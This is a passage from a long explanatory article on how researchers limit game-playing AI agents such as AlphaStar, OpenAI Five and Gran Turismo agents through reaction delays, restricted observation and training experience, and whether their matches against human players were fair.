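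Prediction helped most against strong opponents. When delayed agents played each other, those that predicted all the way to the present won by a wide margin against those that predicted halfway or not at all. Against the built-in opponent, prediction made the agents slightly worse. That opponent is easy to exploit, and running the extra network slowed training.

The researchers also tested their agents against Professor Pro, the top player in the UK, ranked 41st in the world. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, an agent without prediction lost all six games. An agent with prediction won three and lost five at the same delay, although it had trained for only three days and the other agent for seven. At 233 milliseconds, an agent with prediction won two and lost five.

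These games show that an agent with roughly human reaction time can compete with a top player. They don't show how much of its lost strength the agent recovered through prediction, because there were only a few games and no undelayed agent played the same opponent. At a delay of nine steps, or 300 milliseconds, the agent could no longer make its predictions fast enough to play in real time.

People also rely on prediction to make up for their reaction delay, so an agent that does the same isn't cheating. But the same delay is less of a handicap for a player who predicts better, so an agent with human reaction times may still be caught off guard less often than a person.

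The delay imposed on the Smash Bros. agents also left their action rate uncapped. Firoiu and colleagues note that an agent that acts on every second frame makes 1,800 actions a minute, while top StarCraft players rarely exceed 400. By contrast, DeepMind limited AlphaStar's action rate but let its network set much of its own delay.

### Delays drawn from human data

More recent work combines several limits and lets them vary, as they do in people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) uses a "psychological wrapper", a layer of software that controls what passes between an agent and its environment. The wrapper is meant to make simulated partners behave enough like people for another agent to practise teamwork with them. The test game is a version of Lunar Lander, in which the player fires a main engine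 and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft on a pad.

The wrapper imposes three kinds of delay:

- A processing delay, centred between 80 and 110 milliseconds, holds back what the agent sees.
- A mechanical delay of 60 to 80 milliseconds holds back what it does.
- After each action the agent needs 120 to 150 milliseconds to recover before it can start another.

Each simulated partner has its own typical values within these ranges. Whenever the partner starts a new input, the wrapper draws new delays from a bell-shaped distribution with a long tail on the slow side. Psychologists use this distribution for human reaction times because people are usually close to their average, occasionally much slower and hardly ever much faster. The wrapper also hides small changes in speed and angle that a person would not notice.

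The recovery period limits bursts better than a windowed cap does because it applies between each action and the next. Staying idle beforehand doesn't let an agent act faster at an important moment. At these values, an agent can start at most about seven or eight new inputs a second.

Simmons and colleagues compared 45 agents with the wrapper and 45 without it to 20 people new to the game. They measured 22 features of play, such as how long and how often each player pressed the controls, and combined them into one measure of distance from the human group. The agents with the wrapper scored 4.12 and those without it 7.41. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart. So the wrapper made the agents' play more humanlike, but still easy to distinguish from a person's. Because the human group was only 20 people, mostly the researchers' colleagues, the order of these distances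 is more reliable than their size.

The wrapper worked best on the behaviour it limits directly. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, agents with the wrapper 1.62 times and agents without it 6.12 times. But the wrapper made agents less like people in how often they left the controls alone. People and unrestricted agents both touched neither control about 45% of the time, compared with 31% for agents with the wrapper. Agents with the wrapper also differed from one another much less than people did in how long they held down the main engine.

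Unlike people, the simulated partners don't adapt to a teammate over time or see what the teammate is doing, and their delays don't grow with fatigue. Simmons and colleagues plan a 100-participant study to test whether agents trained with these partners work better with people.

Agents corrected a tilt of the spacecraft slightly faster with the wrapper than without it, even though the wrapper should have added at least 140 milliseconds between seeing and acting. They took 131 milliseconds with the wrapper and 146 without it, while people took an average of 286. The delayed agents may have learned to start correcting before the tilt appeared, much as the Smash Bros. agents learned to predict the current state of the game. Simmons and colleagues point out that the wrapper blurs the spacecraft's angle but not the speed at which it is turning, which could help agents do this. An agent can in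 principle use that speed to work out the true angle.

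## What the agent is allowed to see

The Lunar Lander agents received the spacecraft's turning speed as a number, while a person has to judge it by eye. StarCraft II also has many details that are harder for a person to obtain. To check an enemy unit's armour upgrades, for example, a player has to find the unit, click on it and remember the answer. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaStar's input listed the upgrades of enemy units in view, along with the time until each could attack again.

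The rules allow both players to know these things, so the two have equal information. They don't have equal observation, because the person spends time, clicks and memory on what the agent receives all at once. *Observation parity* would mean that the same facts reach both players in the same form and at the same cost. Canaan and colleagues call this "input fairness" and treat it as a matter of degree. The main observation channels, from the least human to the most, are these:

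| Observation channel | What the agent receives | What it is spared |
|---|---|---|
| Structured list of the whole map | Exact values for every visible object | Looking around, recognising objects, judging distances |
| List limited to a camera view | Full details for about one screen of the map | Recognising objects, judging distances |
| Raw pixels | The picture on the screen | Choosing which part of the picture to look at |
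| Pixels with human-like blur and attention | A sharp picture only where the agent directs its gaze | Little or nothing |

### The whole map at once

AlphaStar used a list of the whole map in the ten games it won in December 2018. A post on a StarCraft forum, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), compared this to zooming the camera out as far as possible and stressed that it was not a "maphack", a cheat that reveals areas the game hides from a player.

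AlphaStar used no actions to look around, and it could control units in distant parts of the map together, which it did very effectively against MaNa. Korzekwa couldn't say how large an advantage this was, but thought it was probably significant.

A list can also make a faint signal obvious. Some StarCraft units can cloak themselves, and a person sees only a slight, easily missed shimmer where they stand. DeepMind's researchers said they had added a marker to AlphaStar's input for any position with a cloaked unit. With the marker, the agent no longer had to spot the shimmer, though it still needed a detector to target the unit.

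DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had an implicit focus of attention, because it "switched context" about 30 times a minute, roughly as often as MaNa and TLO. The similar rate is weak evidence of parity, because AlphaStar could still see one battle after turning to another, which a person could not.

### The game AlphaStar lost

After the December matches, DeepMind built a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera and could see details only of what was on its screen. Its internal rating nearly matched that of an agent that could see the whole map, so DeepMind concluded that the whole-map view didn't explain the wins over TLO and MaNa.

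On 24 January 2019, a prototype of the camera version lost a live game to MaNa. MaNa kept flying a transport with a few strong units into the agent's base and out again, and each time the agent brought its whole army back. That gave him time to build a large force of Immortals, which beat the agent's Stalkers. One forum member objected to the headline score of 10–1 and proposed splitting it into 10–0 for the whole-map agents and 0–1 for the camera agent.

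Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss.

The camera may have limited this agent too much. It seemed worse than the earlier agents at handling events on opposite sides of the map, and less likely to split its army. It had to remember what was happening off screen, while the earlier agents could see it.

Or the agent may have needed more training. It had trained for seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. The second week made those agents much stronger. In training games, they won 94% of the time against the agents that had beaten TLO, which had trained for about a week.

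The third possibility is that AlphaStar always had flaws a good player could exploit, and MaNa needed five games to find one. Korzekwa saw some support for this in the ladder games of summer 2019, where agents still didn't seem to have learned to defend against this kind of harassment. But the ladder agents also had to use a camera, which could have caused their mistakes.

Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the short training mattered most, though he finds the third explanation hard to dismiss. DeepMind's researchers also said it was hard to know. The match can't settle the question because DeepMind changed the camera and the training time together, and a loss fits all three explanations. To separate the effects of the camera and the training time, DeepMind would have needed to test agents with and without the camera, each after one week and after two weeks of training, in several games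 against players of MaNa's strength. To test for a lasting flaw, it could have had MaNa try the same harassment against the agents that beat him in December.

DeepMind's internal ratings don't settle the question either, because they came from games between agents. A weakness that no agent in the pool had learned to exploit would not have lowered any agent's rating.

### What the camera changed

Vinyals and colleagues later ran a cleaner test of the camera. They trained agents only to imitate human players, with and without the camera, and had them play the game's built-in "elite" bot. The agent that saw the whole map won 96% of its games and the one with the camera won 87%, so the camera roughly tripled the losses. The restriction therefore makes the game harder for an agent that copies people. But the test didn't measure how much of the difference reinforcement learning would remove, and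 the elite bot is far weaker than a professional.

The camera restriction in the ladder version was also looser than a person's. AlphaStar's list still included the owner and position of each enemy unit outside the camera view, much like a dot on the overview map. The agent could select its own units anywhere on the map, which people can do only by assigning them to groups beforehand. It could also target places outside the camera view more precisely than a person can, though it was less precise than a person when targeting places inside the view.

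Vinyals and colleagues say AlphaStar didn't seem to exploit these extra abilities, because it had learned its habits from people. That is plausible, but they base it on TLO's general impression of the agent. He did notice that with the camera, AlphaStar had a human-like weakness and no longer caught everything when he attacked in several places at once.

Even this version never saw the game's graphics. TechTalks' *DeepMind AlphaStar* (2019) pointed out that the camera only limited how much raw data the agent received, but didn't call that cheating, because nobody would expect a person to play StarCraft from a table of data. That is a reasonable defence of the format, but the table also gives the agent exact values and includes objects hidden behind others on the screen. Designers could remove both without making the agent process images.

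### Looking uses up actions

In a footnote, DeepMind explains that each camera movement counted towards the ladder version's limit of 22 actions in five seconds, although StarCraft's own APM counter ignores camera movements.

Suppose AlphaStar is fighting in two places and switches its view between them once a second. Over five seconds, it uses five of its 22 allowed actions to move the camera and has 17 left for orders. An agent that sees the whole map can use all 22 for orders, which is 29% more under the same cap. The difference is smaller in quiet periods. At 30 camera movements a minute, AlphaStar would use about 11% of its 264 actions on the camera.

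DeepMind originally gave the agent a view of the whole map mainly to save computation. According to its researchers, a game took the agent about 1,000 actions without camera movements and two or three times as many with them, because it had learned from people, who move the camera constantly. Without a camera to move, the December agents could also use all their allowed actions for orders, so DeepMind tightened two limits at once when it restored the camera and lowered the cap.

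### Playing from pixels

An agent that receives only pixels has to find the objects in the picture before it can decide what to do about them. The Capture the Flag agents already did this in 2018. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo, designers switched from giving agents lists to giving them pictures after a machine had already beaten people at the game.

The earlier superhuman agent for the game relied on information from outside the car, such as the exact positions of other vehicles. *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) replaced part of this with the picture on the screen. Its agent reached the top 10% of 28,000 players in time trials, where each car drives alone. The agent still received acceleration and turning speed from the simulator, a difference from human players that the paper acknowledges.

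*A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) then presented an agent that beat the best human drivers in time trials using only a view from the car and measurements a real car could make on board, such as its speed. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to races against other cars, where the agent has to remember where its opponents were when it can no longer see them. This agent consistently beat the game's built-in drivers.

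Giving an agent pixels instead of a list doesn't by itself bring it down to human level. Canaan and colleagues note that an agent playing from pixels can still judge whether a target is in range more accurately than a person can.

Both of these later racing agents were trained using two networks, an *actor* that drives and a *critic* that estimates how well the race is going so that the actor can learn from its choices. The critic received the outside information that the actor lacked. The critic is not used after training, so the finished agent meets the limit on what it may see.

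AlphaStar used the same idea in training, where its critic saw the game from both players' sides. Agents trained this way won 82% of their games against a fixed set of opponents, compared with 22% for agents whose critic saw only one side. A rule that limits what an agent sees during play therefore still allows it a large advantage from what its critic sees in training. People can get a smaller version of this advantage by watching replays from both sides after a game.

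Newer work also uses this help to produce the examples an agent learns from. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) trains agents to turn pixels into key presses and mouse movements without recordings of people. Its software generates whole games, whose internal state includes the target locations and the enemies' paths. A program that can read this state produces demonstrations, and the agent learns to copy them while seeing only the screen.

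### Aids for vision-language agents

Many recent game-playing agents are *vision-language models*, which take in both images and text. Designers often give them extra information or simpler controls. Critics worried that AlphaStar's interface gave a strong player too much help. With vision-language models, the aids often make up for difficulty with things people do easily, though some go beyond what a person gets.

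*Orak* (2025), a benchmark built on commercial video games, comes close to comparing text and images that contain the same information. In one group of games, the text description contained nothing that a screenshot didn't show, but every model did substantially worse from the image alone than from the text. Giving the models both had mixed effects. The test included older models such as GPT-4o, so the drop may be larger or smaller for current ones.

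In two studies, agents performed better when they received text along with images. *Gym-V* (2026) trained agents on four puzzles and games, with or without a caption describing each image, and captions improved the results on all four. In a puzzle about finding the longest path, the agent without captions made little progress, while the agent with them quickly came close to the best possible score. *VisGym* (2026) removed messages that told a model when a move had broken a rule, such as walking into a wall. Every model's average performance fell, even though the image still showed that nothing had moved.

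*VISTA* (2026) is a counterexample. It tested agents on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles drawn on a 64-by-64 grid. Agents that saw the grid as an image did about as well as agents that received it as rows of numbers, and used fewer actions and far fewer tokens. This result probably differs because rows of numbers don't identify any objects, whereas a caption or a game-state description does. Text may therefore help a model mainly when someone has already identified the objects for it.

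Some aids also take over part of the decision. In *Where It Breaks* (2026), a vision-language agent plays Pac-Man by choosing from a menu of routes. The surrounding software uses the game's internal state to draw up the menu and check the risks, then carries out the chosen route, so a good game score would be partly due to the software. *Where It Breaks* also tested how well the model could read the maze. The model transcribed the whole map without error in 48.2% of 531 cases after visual training on one maze size, 75.5% after training on several, and 80.4% after further training of its language component. An error in one map out of five could hurt the play of an agent working alone, but here the menu doesn't depend on the model's reading.

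*RTSGameBench* (2026) gives its agents more information than a person would get. In a real-time strategy game, they receive an overview map, up to four camera views at once, and a text summary from the game engine with the health of every visible unit. Extra time to decide can also help an agent. *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026) describes a benchmark, VideoGameBench, that lets models play in real time or with the game paused while they decide, which separates the quality of their decisions from their speed.

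The same issue arises outside games. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) points out that agents working on websites usually receive a structured description of the page along with the screenshot, and that the description already contains much of what the task requires. The paper's own benchmark allows only pixels.

### Seeing as people see

Giving an agent only pixels still doesn't achieve observation parity, because a camera and an eye take in a picture differently. Canaan and colleagues mention that the human retina has a blind spot and sees less detail away from the centre. A person has to look directly at a health bar to read it, and can't read another on the far side of the screen at the same time. An agent that receives the whole frame can use every part of it equally well.

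Elon Musk's proposed terms for Grok's League of Legends match, which would limit it to a camera with 20/20 vision, are less strict than they sound. Eyesight of 20/20 describes how sharply a person sees at the centre of their gaze, so a camera that sharp across the entire monitor would see far more detail at once than any player.

To match human sight more closely, a designer could blur each frame except around one point and make the agent choose where that point goes. Looking around a single screen would then take time, just as moving the camera across the map does. The designer would still have to decide how fast the point can move and how much the agent can pick up from the blurred area, since people notice movement well in their peripheral vision but not detail.

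### Vision or strategy

A researcher who wants to study strategy may object that all this tests the wrong thing, and Canaan and colleagues take the objection seriously. They argue that if only results from pixels counted, nobody could make meaningful progress on video games until computer vision was essentially solved. They also argue that people who admire an expert player aren't thinking of the ability to recognise patterns of pixels. When AlphaGo played, a person placed its stones and entered its opponent's moves. A camera and a robotic arm would not have made it a better Go player or the match fairer.

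Go players can see the whole board at a glance, but StarCraft players have to decide what to watch, and opponents exploit this by attacking in two places at once. DeepMind described human players as managing an "economy of attention". An agent that never has to choose where to look avoids part of the game's strategy as well as the limits of human eyesight.

Designers can make an agent choose where to look without making it work from pixels. They can give it a list of units, restrict the list to what the agent has chosen to look at, and leave out values that a person couldn't read from the screen. AlphaStar's ladder version restricted the list only in part and left out hardly any of those values. A win under both restrictions would be good evidence about the agent's strategy and attention, even though it had never recognised a unit from its picture.

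Korzekwa set out to describe an agent that almost anybody would accept as clearly better than the best StarCraft players, and he specified that it should receive only screen pixels and have human speed and reactions. Canaan and colleagues would accept results from structured input first and have researchers try to repeat them later with less favourable input. DeepMind went part of the way towards human-like input with AlphaStar's camera, but its researchers said in January 2019 that they had no plans to train a version that played from pixels with a mouse and keyboard.

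## OpenAI Five: human reaction times and machine teamwork

OpenAI Five, like AlphaStar, played from a list of values instead of the picture on the screen. But its average reaction time was close to a person's, and OpenAI said its strength came more from teamwork than from reflexes. If so, its teamwork is a clear example of an advantage that remains when speed is capped.

### How the delay arises

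Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, so each frame lasts 33.3 milliseconds. Because OpenAI Five took in frames in groups of four and responded four frames after each group ended, its delay depended on where in the group an event occurred.

| When the event occurs | Frames until the earliest response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First frame of the group | 8 | 267 ms |
| Second frame | 7 | 233 ms |
| Third frame | 6 | 200 ms |
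| Fourth frame | 5 | 167 ms |

An unexpected event is equally likely to fall on any of the four frames, so the average reaction time is 6.5 frames, or 217 milliseconds. The network could also postpone an action by up to three frames to time it exactly. Berner and colleagues found that it never learned to do this, and that acting immediately worked better.

The human figure of about 250 milliseconds comes from a laboratory study of first-year medical students. People in such tests usually know what signal to expect and make one simple response. A Dota player has to notice which of several heroes has done something, work out what it means and choose a response, which takes longer.

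OpenAI Five's reaction time was also more consistent than a person's, which the averages don't show. Its delay always fell between 167 and 267 milliseconds, whatever was happening in the game. The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* points out that people click almost automatically during routine play but often pause for a second or two before using an important spell. OpenAI Five could act seven or eight times in one second of such a pause.

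In an online discussion started by the writer gwern, one commenter thought the program did better in chaotic team fights than in the more predictable opening phase partly because it didn't slow down when something unexpected happened, as people do. To copy this human slowdown, a designer would have to lengthen the delay in crowded or surprising situations instead of fixing it at a set number of frames.

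### Raising the delay from 80 to 200 milliseconds

The version of OpenAI Five announced in June 2018 reacted in about 80 milliseconds. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, explained the figure in The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*. On average, the program saw an event 1.5 frames after it happened and could respond on the next frame, for a total of 2.5 frames, or roughly 82 milliseconds. The final version took exactly four frames longer on average because the game kept running while the network computed its response.

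In July 2018, before a public match against strong players, OpenAI announced that it had raised OpenAI Five's reaction time to 200 milliseconds. It said it had seen no evidence that the program played differently, and explained that the program's "strength comes more from teamwork and coordination than reflexes".

That explanation may be right, but unchanged play would not prove it. The program might have coped with the delay because it saw so much of the game at once, or because it was good enough to win with slower reactions. Since June, OpenAI had also added more heroes, as well as wards (items that reveal part of the map) and Roshan (a powerful monster that either team can fight for a reward). These additions made it hard to compare the program's play before and after the change in delay.

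OpenAI could have tested whether reaction time mattered by training agents that differed only in their delay, for example 80, 200, 300 and 500 milliseconds, and having them play one another and human teams. Berner and colleagues published no experiment that varied the delay, though they tested other settings in small training runs of about a week.

Each delay would need several runs, because even identical runs ended up about two points apart on OpenAI's rating scale. An agent rated 8.3 points higher than its opponent wins about 80% of the time, so one rated two points higher wins about 58%. A single run per delay could easily miss an effect of that size. Short runs also produce fairly weak agents, and the importance of reflexes might differ against professionals.

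The claim about teamwork needs a separate test that weakens coordination without changing the reaction delay. For example, OpenAI could have built a team from two separately trained agents. Each hero would be as skilled as before, but its teammates would no longer share all its habits. If the mixed team did much worse than either original team, coordination between copies probably mattered a great deal.

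### Five copies of one policy

A separate copy of the same network controlled each of the five heroes. The copies had identical learned parameters, but each kept its own memory of the game. At every step, each copy received about 16,000 values covering up to 189 units.

Because a Dota team shares its vision, the five copies received almost the same observation. The observations differed in a few details, such as the terrain around each hero, its distance from other units and its previous action. An extra input identified the hero each copy controlled, to keep all five from choosing the same action.

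The policy can be written roughly as π(a | o, h), the probability of action a given the shared observation history o and the hero h. A copy that controls one hero contains the same policy as its teammates, so it has much of what it needs to predict their actions. I don't know of any evidence that the network explicitly makes such predictions. But every teammate in training was another copy, so training favoured actions that fitted well with what the copies tended to do. Any predictions would have been imperfect, because each copy had its own memory and sampled its actions at random.

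In June 2018, OpenAI said there was no explicit communication channel between the heroes' networks. This surprised Irpan (2018), who had expected each agent to need at least a report of its teammates' actions, until he realised that the observations already contained this information. If a teammate's position has changed, it has moved, and if it has less mana (the resource that powers spells) and one of its spells has just become unavailable, it has cast that spell.

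The final network did have a small direct link between the copies. Each copy first turned its own observation into a long list of numbers. At each position in the first quarter of that list, the system gave all five copies the largest of their five values. For example, if the values at one position were 0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0 and 0.4, every copy received 0.7.

OpenAI added this link so that each copy could respond to the few inputs that only its teammates had. In principle, the copies could also have learned to use it to pass messages, for example about what one of them had just done. Berner and colleagues thought the agent might not have needed the differing inputs, but they didn't test this, so it's unclear how much the link contributed.

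### Rewarding the whole team

OpenAI used a setting called "team spirit" to control how far each hero shared its teammates' rewards during training. If hero i earns a reward of ρᵢ, and the average across the team is ρ̄, the reward used to train that hero is

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where τ is team spirit, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose one hero earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing. With τ at 0, that hero keeps all of it. With τ at 0.5, it gets 0.6 and each teammate gets 0.1. With τ at 1, all five get 0.2.

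The same rule applied to penalties. A hero's death carried a one-point penalty, but at full team spirit all five heroes shared it equally, losing 0.2 points each. The hero that died therefore lost no more than its teammates did, and training favoured a sacrifice whenever the team as a whole gained more than it lost.

OpenAI raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1 during training because shared rewards make it harder for a beginner to learn which of its own actions helped. In short tests, agents with no team spirit learned fastest at first, but agents with values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them. Berner and colleagues expected a value of 1 to work best later in training, though the tests didn't run long enough to show it.

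Blitz, a professional commentator who played against the June 2018 version, said it felt like "five selfless players" who knew a good general strategy. In April 2019 OpenAI let people play alongside some of the copies. OpenAI (2019) quotes Sheever, a Dota broadcaster, saying that one of her computer teammates "gave his life for me", and that she rarely got that kind of trust from human teammates. OpenAI had never trained the program to play with people and was surprised by how well it worked. The copies' teamwork evidently didn't depend entirely on having identical teammates, although OpenAI gave no measure of how well the mixed teams played.

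### Coordinating without talking

In a team fight, each of the five human players sees their own screen and has to look up or ask whether a teammate's spell is ready. Calling out "I'll stun him, then you attack" takes a second or more, and the others have to hear it and react. OpenAI Five's copies could see all their teammates' spells at every step. When one cast a spell, the rest could respond to its effect within 167 to 267 milliseconds, as they could to anything else.

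Talking has the advantage that people can agree on a plan before any of them starts to carry it out. OpenAI Five's copies couldn't announce plans in words, but they could still form compatible ones. To look for signs of such plans, Berner and colleagues trained small extra networks to predict, from each copy's memory, whether its hero would soon help destroy a particular enemy building.

The researchers examined the first game against OG, the world champions at the time. In several cases, all five heroes were predicted to join an attack, and all five did. In others, one or two heroes were not predicted to join, and the replay showed them busy elsewhere on the map. When two heroes attacked a tower and the human team chased them away, the predictions for both heroes rose and then fell back to zero.

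The copies' memories therefore contained information about joint attacks before they happened. There was no comparable measure of the human team's plans, so this doesn't show that the copies coordinated better than OG. OG's players might also have known well in advance which of them would join an attack.

Limiting each hero's reaction time leaves the shared view and the shared policy in place. To restrict coordination, a designer could show each copy only what a person could see on one screen, delay its information about teammates, remove the link between networks, or allow only short messages. Jaderberg and colleagues' Capture the Flag agents each played from their own first-person view, and Simmons and colleagues' Lunar Lander partners can't see what their teammate is doing. But these systems have teams of two, so they don't show how well five copies would play Dota with a restricted view.

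### From losing to winning

OpenAI Five's record against strong human teams improved sharply between August 2018 and April 2019, although its reaction time stayed at about 200 milliseconds. These are the main matches that Berner and colleagues list after OpenAI raised the reaction delay, with the program's wins first.

| Date | Human team | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Blitz and four other strong players | 2–1 |
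| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0–1 |
| 23 August 2018 | Team of Chinese stars | 0–1 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 |

The match on 5 August shows how much depended on the choice of heroes. OpenAI (2018) used the program's own estimates of its chance of winning to rate all 11 million possible match-ups, and a search then picked the best available hero at each turn. Human observers thought the sides were about even after the heroes were chosen for the first game, but the program estimated its chance of winning at 95% and won in under 22 minutes.

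For the third game, the audience deliberately chose a bad set of heroes for the program. Its estimated chance of winning was 2.9%, and it lost. It had beaten the same people twice that day with the same delay and the same kind of teamwork. One game is weak evidence, but the estimates suggest that choosing heroes well gave the program a large advantage before anyone had to react.

The two games later that month took place at The International, Dota's annual world championship. The opponents were much stronger, and a third party had chosen both sides' heroes. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) describes another change, to the couriers that carry items to the heroes. Each team now had one courier that opponents could kill, instead of an invulnerable one for each hero. The program had trained under this rule for only six days.

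OpenAI didn't think the courier had caused the losses. It said the program needed more training and bug fixes, and that some of its behaviour was still scripted. Too many things changed at once to tell which mattered most, but fast, consistent reactions and a shared view of the game weren't enough to beat top players. During the loss to paiN, The Register noticed the program wasting powerful spells when few or no enemies were nearby.

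OpenAI attributed its later victory over OG to eight times as much training compute. But it had also more than tripled the size of the network three days after the loss to the Chinese stars, according to Berner and colleagues' list of updates. The version that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the one that had played at The International. OpenAI cautioned that these games used newer rules, which the older version hadn't trained on.

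Irpan thought the program's reactions looked more believable against OG, and wondered whether OpenAI had added more delay. But the published average reaction times are almost the same, 200 milliseconds in July 2018 and 217 for the final version. The program may have started using its speed in less noticeable ways, or viewers may find small differences in reaction time hard to judge.

After OpenAI Five beat OG, OpenAI opened it to the public to see whether anyone could find a reliable way to beat it. Of the 3,193 teams that played, 29 won at least one game, and together they won 42 of the 7,257 games. N0tail, one of OG's players, had predicted that his team would start winning "very reliably" if it could play 50 games. The public trial doesn't rule this out, because it lasted only four days and most of the teams were far below OG's level.

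### Getting stronger under the same delay

OpenAI had changed the program many times during its ten months of training. In 2019 it trained a second agent from scratch, called Rerun, using only the final version of the game and the network. This took two months and about a fifth of the compute used for the original. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it.

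Rerun also acted on every fourth frame, so a faster cycle of seeing and acting can't explain its win rate. OpenAI Five had already beaten the world champions under this limit, and Rerun was much stronger under the same limit. A cap on reaction time therefore can't keep a program near human strength, even if the program and human players are well matched when the designer sets the cap.

Rerun may have coordinated better, made better decisions or made better use of the same 217 milliseconds, for example by learning which spells were worth interrupting. We can't tell which from this result, so we can't conclude that reaction time didn't matter. The 98% also comes from games between two programs, and Rerun's advantage over people might have been smaller or larger than its advantage over OpenAI Five.

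### Was the comparison fair?

Critics thought the program had advantages that its average reaction time didn't reflect. The AI researcher Mike Cook, whom gwern quotes, accepted that its reaction time was comparable to a human's but called its information processing superhuman. Within each 200 milliseconds, it read the entire visible state of the game, including information that was off screen or that a person would have to click to see.

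The list of inputs in Berner and colleagues' paper supports him. The program received every visible unit's health over the last 16 steps, or about two seconds. It also received the time left on temporary effects and an estimate of when incoming projectiles would hit. According to The Register, it could work out the exact range of its attacks, which human players can't do.

Brockman replied that map awareness is a basic skill for people too, since they can scroll, use the minimap and jump between units with shortcut keys. Berner and colleagues acknowledged that the program saw everything at once, but didn't think this seriously distorted the comparison. OpenAI wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and producing pictures for every training game would have made the project many times more expensive. These are good reasons for the design, but they don't show that it had little effect on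 the results.

The program's information was also incomplete in some ways. Until shortly before June 2018, its inputs left out areas where projectiles were raining down, which people can see on the screen. It learned to walk out of these areas when its health dropped, but not to avoid walking in. But the program may have had information that its opponents lacked when it beat Blitz's team. According to the list of updates, OpenAI removed what it called "cheating" observations on 18 August 2018, after that match.

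Viewers complained most about how quickly OpenAI Five stopped opponents from casting spells. One of its heroes, Lion, can "hex" an enemy, briefly preventing it from attacking or casting. In *OpenAI Five Benchmark*, a thread opened by gwern, a viewer described enemies being hexed as they came into view, before a trained person could have taken in what was happening. Some viewers doubted that the delay was really 200 milliseconds. Others believed the figure but still thought the play was superhuman, because the program constantly tracked everything it could see.

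The second explanation fits what OpenAI published. A person who is looking at another part of the fight won't respond to a new threat in 250 milliseconds, however good their reflexes are. OpenAI Five had no such lapses, and all five copies registered the threat at the same step, including whichever one had a hex ready. In June 2018, OpenAI argued that the differences from human players mattered most in one-on-one games, and that even those were fairly equal because people had learned from and adapted to its earlier one-on-one bot.

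OpenAI Five could also play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and a few items that let a player control several units at once were banned. Irpan found the small pool disappointing, because strategies that work with 17 heroes might not work in the full game. OpenAI had spent several weeks trying to train with up to 25 heroes, but the system's play with the new ones reached only about the level of the top 5% of players and wasn't improving fast enough to be ready for the match against OG.

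Berner and colleagues later found that early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, and suggested that a full-scale agent could handle the larger pool with a similar amount of extra training. They warned that the slowdown might get worse later in training, and the trial with 25 heroes gives reason to expect that it would. The restriction applied to both sides but put the professionals at a greater disadvantage, because the program had trained for exactly this version of the game, while they couldn't use their knowledge of the other 100 heroes.

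## Experience, memory and tirelessness

Before its matches, OpenAI Five had practiced its restricted version of Dota far more than any person had. A longer reaction delay during play couldn't change that.

A limit on speed applies to one action or a short run of actions. It doesn't reduce an agent's experience or stored knowledge, because these are already part of the policy before the first action, and an agent can run any policy under the same limit, however much training produced it. The limit doesn't remove tirelessness either. Detecting tirelessness requires comparing an agent's early decisions with its decisions hours later, which a check on five seconds of play can't do.

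### Years of practice in a day

In June 2018, OpenAI reported that OpenAI Five played 180 years' worth of games against itself every day, equivalent to about 65,700 games running round the clock at normal speed. The system used 256 graphics processors and 128,000 ordinary processor cores, and all the games trained the same network. Berner and colleagues explain that in the final system, the machines running the games sent short stretches of play to other machines, which used them to adjust the network. The games switched to the new version about once a minute, so anything the network learned from one game was soon in use in all the others.

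A professional who plays eight hours a day, every day, for ten years accumulates 29,200 hours, or 3.3 years of continuous play. OpenAI Five would play that much in 27 minutes. The most experienced AlphaStar agents had about 200 years of play, or 60 such careers. DeepMind's researchers put this at roughly 10 million games of ten minutes each.

However, the agents learned very little from each game. OpenAI Five needed more play than a professional has in a whole career to learn what beginners are taught first. In its first games, its heroes wandered aimlessly around the map. They took several hours of training to start dividing up the map's main routes and collecting gold from weak units, and several days to use basic human strategies consistently.

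OpenAI Five improved quickly in calendar time. The 23 April 2018 version was the first to beat OpenAI's scripted bot. The 6 June version beat a team of employees from Valve, the company that makes Dota, and won two of its first three games against a semi-professional team in the top 1% of players.

After the December 2018 matches, DeepMind's Oriol Vinyals said he was most interested in the challenge of learning faster from fewer examples. He hoped AlphaStar could eventually adapt to new opponents instead of playing with a fixed network.

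The variety of an agent's practice matters as well as the amount. In March 2017, OpenAI's first Dota agent beat other bots but struggled against people. OpenAI then randomly varied the units' health, speed and starting level during training, and the agent began to beat people. When a test player later found a way to win consistently, OpenAI increased the variation and the player started to lose.

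### What a cap on practice would measure

A designer could limit experience directly by stopping training after a set number of games or hours. Researchers call this sample-limited evaluation when they use it to compare learning methods. It works well there because an agent that plays better after the same amount of practice has learned more from it. The right cap is much less clear if the aim is to put an agent and a person on equal terms.

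A person and an AI agent with equal hours of play would not have equal experience. Canaan and colleagues point out that people bring knowledge from the rest of their lives to a game. They expect dragons to be dangerous and coins to be worth collecting, and they guess that a cracked wall will break if they bomb it. A network that starts from random behaviour has to discover all this.

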